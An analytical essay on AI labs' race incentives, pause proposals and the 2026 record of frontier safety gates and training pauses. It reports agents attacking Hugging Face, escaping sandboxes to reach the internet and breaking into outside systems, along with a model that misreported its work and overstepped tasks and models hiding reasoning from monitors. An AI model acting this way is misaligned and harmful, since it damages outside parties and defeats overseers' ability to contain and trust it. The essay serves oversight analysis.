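Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported a growing view among AI developers that they might soon need to slow down, but that doing so alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both race.

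Here is an example with invented numbers. Success is worth 100 to the lab that gets there first and 50 to the other, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. The chance of disaster is 5% if both labs go slowly, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Labs that go at the same speed are equally likely to be first. The table gives the average result for one lab.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
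| Lab slows down | 71 | 40 |
| Lab races | 80 | 45 |

The lab should race in either case, and so should its rival, so both end up with 45 instead of 71.

If a lab racing alone causes a disaster 35% of the time, racing against a slow rival is worth only 65, less than the 71 from slowing down together. The lab should still race if its rival does (45 against 33), but it no longer has a reason to break an agreement that the rival is keeping. With these numbers, that reason disappears when the chance that a lab racing alone causes a disaster passes about 29%.

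The dispute over racing is largely about which of these situations the labs are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, which it sets out as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing adds to the risks, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

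*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and everyone suffers if there is a catastrophe. Competitors in the model race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, although in investment theory a costlier mistake normally makes waiting more valuable.

The rule for starting early helps explain how this can happen, because it includes only the risk that the project itself adds. If a rival is certain to deploy a system with a 10% chance of disaster, a lab that deploys an equally dangerous one first may think it has added no risk, however bad the disaster would be. But if the rival is hurrying only because the lab is, the lab's decision to race helps create the danger. A lab's managers should therefore find out how the rival would respond before they treat the rival's risks as inevitable.

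### How much time a lead buys

Labs that are ahead can use their lead to proceed more cautiously. Suppose the best developer outside an agreement is nine months behind the labs that signed it, and keeps its normal pace. If the signatories go at half speed, the outsider catches up after 18 months. The signatories will have done nine months' worth of work in that time, so they gain nine extra months, the length of their lead. If the outsider depends partly on copying them and slows to three-quarters speed, it takes 36 months to catch up and they gain 18.

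Published descriptions of the leads are less exact. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that other companies will find it hard to catch them. Chris McGuire, a former US security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in making its own advanced chips, but a shortage of chips does not necessarily delay its models by the same amount of time.

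None of these statements gives the lead in months of model progress. Researchers could measure it by timing how long a rival takes to match a benchmark score after the leading lab first reaches it. Repeating this on several benchmarks would show whether the gap is growing and how often the leader changes. The scores are a weak guide if the rival trains specifically for the benchmark.

Public scores also omit models that labs keep private. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe that their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. If they are right, a follower could match the best public model and still be far behind. That would give the leaders more time than the scores suggest, though outsiders could not easily confirm it.

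### Whether a pause would make later progress more abrupt

Opponents of a pause often argue that it would create an overhang, a stock of unused computing power that labs would put into much larger models as soon as the pause ended. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every six months, and a lab trains a new model at each doubling. If the lab pauses for two years, its next model can use 16 times as much computing power as its last. Researchers would then face the problems of four generations at once, without having studied the models in between.

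After a two-year pause, a lab has no more computing power than it would have had otherwise, and its models are weaker in the meantime. The pause makes one step in capability larger but does not make powerful AI arrive sooner. Factories might also produce fewer chips if labs could not use them for training, although companies would still want some to run existing models.

A pause could also end gradually. If labs doubled the size of their training runs every three months, they would take a year to reach the 16-fold increase and could test the models along the way. But each lab would be tempted to skip the intermediate sizes, so a gradual end would require the same kind of enforcement as the pause.

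Two versions of the overhang argument are harder to answer. If only the leading labs pause, their rivals may catch up, and the race that follows will be closer and more dangerous. And during a pause on large training runs, researchers can still find better training methods through small experiments, which are harder to monitor. The overhang argument is a good reason to plan how a pause will end and whom it will cover, but a weaker reason to reject a pause, because safety researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models.

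### What people proposed in 2026

Most of the public proposals came from people building the technology. In June, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not ask for an immediate pause. Fortune (2026) found their wording careful and slightly vague, which may have made it easier for people with different views to sign. One signatory, John Schulman, said that the letter helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge would be useful if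 each lab were willing to slow down but unsure whether the others were.

In September Amodei went further and argued that labs must improve their models more slowly. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* gives his two reasons: AI systems were getting better at developing AI, and OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each lab, coordination among labs in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian states where possible. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also agreed to admit evaluators to OpenAI.

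The labs and the White House still had strong reasons to continue. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a public share sale in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), so it now has many more investors who would lose money if it fell behind.

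On 30 November Amodei published more detailed proposals. Ya Libnan reports that they include independent audits, government authority to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next. The wait is aimed directly at the automation deadline, because it slows development proportionally more as development gets faster. If a generation of models takes 180 days to develop, a 90-day wait adds 50% to that time. If automated researchers could develop one in ten days, the same wait would make the process take ten times as long.

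Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, proposed a shared limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which labs could raise only after proving their safeguards. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Such a limit needs a measure of intelligence that labs cannot easily manipulate, and the disagreements between existing benchmarks suggest that finding one will be difficult.

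David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can afford the fixed costs of compliance and small companies cannot. His objection is reasonable for small custom models that pose little danger, but safety advocates worry about powerful models that anyone can download and alter. In Armstrong's model, fewer competitors usually means less risk, so a rule that kept some firms out could make the race safer. It would also leave more power with the remaining firms, a drawback the model does not include.

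Others want more than a slowdown. AI Safety Newsletter reports that over 50,000 people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that supports a moratorium on superintelligence. According to Ya Libnan, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. *Coordinated Pausing* offers an approach between a slowdown and a general halt, in which test results determine when developers pause. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

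The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also back coordination. In a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law on the subject, according to Ya Libnan.

### What the United States and China have agreed

US officials most often cite competition with China as the reason for not slowing down. After Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that US labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

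The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk about AI risks. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). Bessent said future talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control (Yeni Safak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). He later said the countries planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (UA.News, *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*).

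Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up an incident channel, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the two governments could achieve together.

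Progress in Shenzhen was modest. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported the agreement but gave no details of the guardrails. Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

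Nothing in these reports would limit how fast either country develops AI. A country can report accidents, share its testing methods and keep people in charge of its weapons while it trains larger models as quickly as possible. The talks could still help a later agreement, because officials who have handled incidents together would have some experience of each other's honesty.

Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. In the race model, the tighter restrictions may lengthen the American lead, which would let US labs be more careful, but they may also increase enmity, which would have the opposite effect. The level of safety a leader can maintain is its lead divided by enmity, so if both rise by half, that level stays the same.

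### What would show that an agreement can move the deadline

A signature shows that a lab or a government wants others to believe it will slow down. What its rivals do next would be stronger evidence. UA.News reports that Anthropic had planned to start the main training run for its next top model in November but will now wait until January or later. If other leading labs also start their next large runs later than planned, that would suggest that the deadline set by rivals depends partly on Anthropic's pace. If they speed up to take advantage of the delay, that would suggest the opposite. One case would prove little, since a lab may delay a run because its chips are late.

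Labs also need to be able to verify each other's compliance. Inspectors can look for large training runs by checking data centres' chip and electricity use, and evaluators inside a lab can see what its staff are working on. They could test these methods by asking a lab to hide a run from them. If they failed to find it, the labs could not rely on each other's promises, even sincere ones.

The most convincing evidence that a lab can be trusted to keep an agreement would be that it kept one when it stood to gain by breaking it. Altman promised to admit evaluators within hours of Amodei, so labs can copy each other's commitments quickly. But evaluators do not by themselves slow development, and a lab that is behind and has a chance to overtake gives up much more by waiting. If it waits anyway, its rivals have a reason to trust it next time.

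Developers outside the agreement may still set a deadline that its members cannot change. The members should therefore keep measuring how far behind the best outsider is, and agree in advance how much of that lead they will give up in order to be more careful. The Manhattan Project kept its pace after its leaders learned that Germany was far from having a bomb. A lab that says it is hurrying because of China could publish how large a lead it would need before slowing down, so that others could check whether it does.

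## Where AI labs place their gates, and how the gates have held

The leading AI labs have published policies for holding back a model that is too dangerous. The policies define capability thresholds and describe the safeguards a lab should have in place when a model crosses one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three of these policies and found that all of them include conditions for halting development. Labs stopped work several times in 2026, so outsiders can compare the policies with what the labs did.

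### From training to public release

A new model usually passes through four stages. The lab trains and tests it, the lab's staff use it, selected customers try it, and finally the public can use it. A lab needs different evidence for each stage because the possible harm differs.

| Stage | Possible harm before the next gate | Evidence to ask for first |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | The model gets out of its test environment and interferes with other people's computers | Attempts to break out have failed, and monitors notice them |
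| Internal use | The model sabotages the lab's work, or an employee misuses it | The model behaves as intended when it has real access |
| Limited release | A selected customer misuses the model or relies on it too much | The lab has vetted its customers and can withdraw access |
| Public release | Many people try to misuse the model at once | The safeguards resist determined attackers |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, counts both kinds of release as one stage, called external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move to external deployment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

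A gate at release was reasonable when models only wrote text, because an unreleased model had few ways to hurt anyone. Labs now train models to use tools. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, often by running code, and receives a reward if it succeeds. That code can affect other computers, so an untested model may cause harm before release, while it is still learning how to behave.

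In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an OpenAI research environment. A pre-release review could not have prevented the attack because the agents had not yet reached that stage.

Internal use carries a less visible risk. A lab's staff may use a model to write the code that trains its successor, or to test whether that successor is safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the possibility that a model could manipulate both the code and the tests. The lab might then open later gates based on false evidence.

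The rules are nevertheless looser for internal use than for external deployment. Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. Its staff may therefore use the model for weeks before outsiders can read the analysis. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to show how it complies with new laws, covers external deployment but only some internal use.

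### What the three policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, so there is a gate within the training stage. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

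The weak point is the word "sufficient". The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". One reviewer might accept a 1% chance of failure and another insist on one in a million, and both could say they had followed the framework.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council approve a response plan. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews, which had covered public launches, to some large internal deployments.

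Anthropic used to attach fixed lists of safeguards to its thresholds, but now relies mainly on written arguments. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

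| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Several, of which automated research triggers the strictest rules | High or Critical capability | Critical capability levels, with earlier alerts |
| What the lab has to produce | An argument that benefits justify the risks | Sufficient safeguards | A response plan and, for some deployments, a safety review |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with advice | Internal councils |
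| Effect of careless rivals | Removes the commitment to delay | May relax the requirements | May affect whether the company follows its framework |

All three companies have kept the option of responding to what rivals do. OpenAI had earlier said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if another lab had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar measures.

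Under these clauses, as under the rule for starting early, a lab counts only the risk it adds itself, so one lab's carelessness could allow the others to relax their gates.

Anthropic has one useful protection against this. If it relies heavily on the argument that others pose the same risk anyway, its board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also acknowledge a risk that is significant in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

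### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In the stricter first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2025 text of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the threshold or had the required safeguards.

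In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0. It argued that developers faced a collective action problem. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

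Anthropic retained a promise to delay in two situations. Both depend on a model being "highly capable", meaning either that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or that automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. If a normal year of progress has the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the pace would have the effect of an 81-fold increase in one year.

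| Situation when Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it has a strong argument for safety or loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with one can argue convincingly for its safety | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor with weak precautions has one or soon will | No promise to delay |

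The last row is the close race, which is the most dangerous case in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The first row may seldom apply, because Anthropic would need clear evidence about what its competitors are about to build, and labs keep their best models private. Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

Critics replied that the old pledge had read as unconditional. If Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that in 2023, and people who trusted or joined the company because of the pledge would have known how far to rely on it. Their point is strong, since a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is hard. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it withdrew the pledge before any rival had forced it to choose.

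In Anthropic's defence, changing a promise in advance is more honest than breaking it when it falls due. The argument about rivals is also sound if they would carry on. But the company could have kept a narrower promise, such as pausing for a fixed time to repair a known fault, which would reduce its lead only slightly.

After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought pausing appropriate. It later wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing. That leaves the decision to its managers when they are under the most pressure, which a gate is supposed to prevent.

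### How the gates held in 2026

OpenAI's clearest use of a gate came in August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

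Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI acted on the model's test results before it reported any harm from the model. OpenAI treated doubt about whether Astra had crossed the threshold as a reason to act, instead of waiting for proof. But staff were already using Astra in ways that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI would have had to stop less work if it had run the tests earlier in training, or if it had prepared for the Critical level before its models approached it.

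Axios later reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI released the rest of the model in September. This gate between limited and public release separated a dangerous ability from the product most customers wanted.

Other stops came after something had gone wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and the concern about Astra. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and test them for weaknesses. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer and restarted on 28 August.

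In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and it paused the training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

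The second pause casts doubt on the first, because OpenAI's agents could still find ways out of its research environments in late September, even though the company had tested those environments in August. Some of the weaknesses may have been new, since the company had changed its systems in the meantime, but the August tests still did not provide enough evidence to restart safely.

The second pause lasted eleven days, but that is little evidence of whether it was long enough. The number of new weaknesses the agents were still finding in the final days would be more useful. If that number had fallen close to zero, OpenAI had a reason to stop looking. If it was steady, more weaknesses probably remained, much as frequent design changes late in a weapon's construction show that its design has not settled.

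Anthropic also stopped work after failures. It disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. In August it reported that it had halted outside evaluations of cyber capability and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI next withheld a release in September, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave these reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to train new models from the same base.

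| Stop | What prompted it | Before reported harm? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some work on Astra, August | Tests of capability | Yes | Work resumed as OpenAI secured each environment |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | The Hugging Face attack and doubts about Astra | No | Training resumed in August |
| Anthropic's halted tests and training | Came after its models broke into outside systems | No | The training pause lasted several weeks |
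| OpenAI's second training pause, September | A model reached the internet | No | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Tests of honesty and staying within a task | Yes | OpenAI withheld the model but kept its base |

The gates that stopped work in time relied on tests of the model, while most of the later pauses came after a lab had failed to contain it. The labs had looked for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, but had not required equally good evidence that their test environments would contain the model.

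OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is also weaker evidence that gates hold than it first appears. Sam Altman said withholding the model was part of the normal course of business, since it would not have been good for users. A model that misleads customers about its work is a poor product, so the decision served OpenAI's commercial interests as well as safety. It would be stronger evidence if a lab withheld a model that customers loved but that had failed a test for a danger they could not see.

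Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new security requirements caused significant costs and delays to research. The extra monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it covers. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and its staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within another 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. The monitoring can therefore limit an incident that develops slowly, but it cannot replace a gate if the harm would be quick and irreversible.

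### What a safety case for training would have to show

On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI proposed a gate inside the training stage. Under its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a lab would have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea from deploying a model to developing one.

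In a safety case, the lab has to state what it claims and explain why the evidence supports the claim, so a list of passed tests is not enough. For a training run, the main claim might be that the run will not cause serious harm outside the lab. OpenAI's guidelines suggest three arguments to support this claim.

1. The training will not teach the model to misbehave. Staff and AI agents check the training tasks for faults that would reward cheating, and the lab tracks whether the model can tell when it is being tested.

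2. If the model misbehaves anyway, it cannot get out. The lab attacks its own test environments, using versions of the model saved during the run, and repairs what it finds.

3. If the model tries to get out, people will know in time. Monitors watch its actions, the lab keeps records that nobody can alter, and training pauses automatically if staff do not answer a serious alert.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives many of these details and notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Internal and external deployment would need their own safety cases.

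The three arguments give the most assurance when their errors are independent. If each has a one in ten chance of being wrong, independent errors would make all three wrong only once in 1,000 cases. But if one cause can defeat them all, the chance that all three are wrong could be as high as one in ten. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports claims that some advanced internal models conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations. Such a model could pass the behavioural tests and deceive the monitors, so a safety case would have to show why the same deception would not defeat both.

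A model that fails every attempt in an escape test could also still escape during training. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be slightly below 0.3% per attempt, since even a 0.3% rate would produce that result about 5% of the time. A training run may include a million attempts at tasks. If the model tried to escape in one in 100 of them, a 0.3% success rate would mean about 30 escapes. The lab therefore needs a further reason to believe that escape is much harder than the tests can establish, such as the lack of a physical connection to the internet.

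The proposal is stricter than the earlier policies about who may approve a run. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, another employee must write a dissenting report on weaknesses in the case, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run.

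If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw, they will stop the run 50% of the time when two must agree and 87.5% of the time when any one of them can veto it. Individual vetoes help much less if all three reviewers rely on the same information or want the same result. They also stop more safe runs, which is an acceptable tradeoff when a mistake could harm people outside the lab.

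Under the guidelines, auditors and the board's safety committee would also have enough access to check the case. If somebody found a new flaw that undermined the case, the lab would pause every affected run. This rule would have applied to the September incident, because a configuration error had invalidated the claim that the model could not reach the internet.

Zvi calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that following them all would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that a safety case built from a list of known risks will omit the unknown ones, a problem the physicists at Trinity also faced. He also wants labs to count a failed escape attempt as an incident. That is a good suggestion, because a blocked attempt is evidence against the first of the three arguments even though the second held.

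It is too early to judge how much effect the guidelines have had. When OpenAI published them, it was still writing a framework to turn them into rules. In November it said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Outsiders would learn more if the company published one of these cases, with the dissenting report and the response.

### Who outside the lab can check

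A lab that writes, reviews and approves its own safety case is checking its own work, as the physicists did with their bomb. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Huamani and Chan report that these evaluators would have offices, access badges, company laptops and "ongoing, employee-like access". They could therefore see how models are trained and used internally, which an evaluator who receives a finished model cannot.

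Earlier outside reviews show why this could help. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but in October the two groups said they had not verified the repairs. Outside evaluators need to be able to return and check such repairs.

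Evaluators also need the power to act on their findings. They could report to the board, publish their conclusions or, in the strongest version, refuse to let a run continue. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers of its Risk Reports let them publish their disagreements, apart from confidential details, and the company intends to choose reviewers with no financial interest in it. But Anthropic must obtain an external review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the Trust asks for one. The reviewers have 30 days to comment and may finish after the board has seen the report.

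The labs have also supported an outside body that would test models. In July Demis Hassabis proposed one modelled on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The labs would pay for it, but independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, labs would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Later, they might need to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

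This would give the public a common gate for releases, with the decision made by someone outside the company. But a test in the last 30 days before release would come after months of training and possibly internal use. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

The US government has already acted as a gate, but an unpredictable one. *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House official, describes how the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. It argues that a nominally voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system, and that nobody knew what a lab had to show to get a licence. Such a system can stop a dangerous release, but it gives labs little guidance on how to make the next one safer.

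Other checks are weaker or still undecided. In September six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them choose their own thresholds and does not require an independent audit. A lab with a vague framework can therefore comply more easily than one with a strict framework. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its safeguards.

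An audit law could correct this by specifying what auditors must see, including internal models and the results of failed tests. It would also have to protect auditors from the labs they examine. If a lab chooses its auditor and can replace it every year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

### Questions for judging a lab's gates

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a gate from the lab's own documents, including whether the lab set the threshold before it had the results. Anthropic has revised its automated research threshold twice since February. The second test for a highly capable model is a doubled pace of progress, and the July revision clarifies that this test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other causes slow it by as much. Anthropic's reason was that progress might not accelerate further in that case. It logged the change publicly, so readers can judge it. A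 change deserves more suspicion if a lab makes it shortly after a model has approached the threshold.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first limit shared between labs to depend on how well people can monitor a model. It has not yet settled the exact threshold or how a lab would pass, so nobody can say that a lab has failed.

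Before running a test, the lab should also be able to name a result that would stop the project, and it should try hard to find that result. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. If a model can do a dangerous task in 20% of attempts, a single trial will usually miss this, while ten trials have an 89% chance of revealing it.

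Labs can replace tests with judgement without announcing it. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It sensibly published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. When a lab cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it should act as though the model has, as OpenAI did with Astra.

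It also matters whether a delay would hurt the person who decides. A chief executive answers for the release date and the company's income as well as for safety. A head of safety with a veto is better placed, but still works for that chief executive. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and said that the leading companies were not nearly careful enough. Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes his argument that rules and laws are not enough without a change in culture. Robinson is only one former employee, but he saw how the company prepared its evidence. A lab can reduce the problem by giving an outside reviewer a veto, or by not tying its safety leaders' pay to launches.

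Finally, outsiders should ask how often a lab's gate has stopped a model or training run. If one model in ten has a serious fault and the gate catches every fault, the chance that 20 models in a row pass is 12%. A long record without a failure therefore suggests either that the models are unusually good or that the gate cannot stop a model. To tell these apart, outsiders need to know how many models and training runs the lab reviewed, how many it stopped, and how many it later had to withdraw.

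The record should include what happened after each stop. A lab that restarts should say what evidence changed its decision and who checked that evidence. It should also report whether its staff still use a model it considers unfit for release, since they can keep using it for months after the lab tells the public that the gate held.
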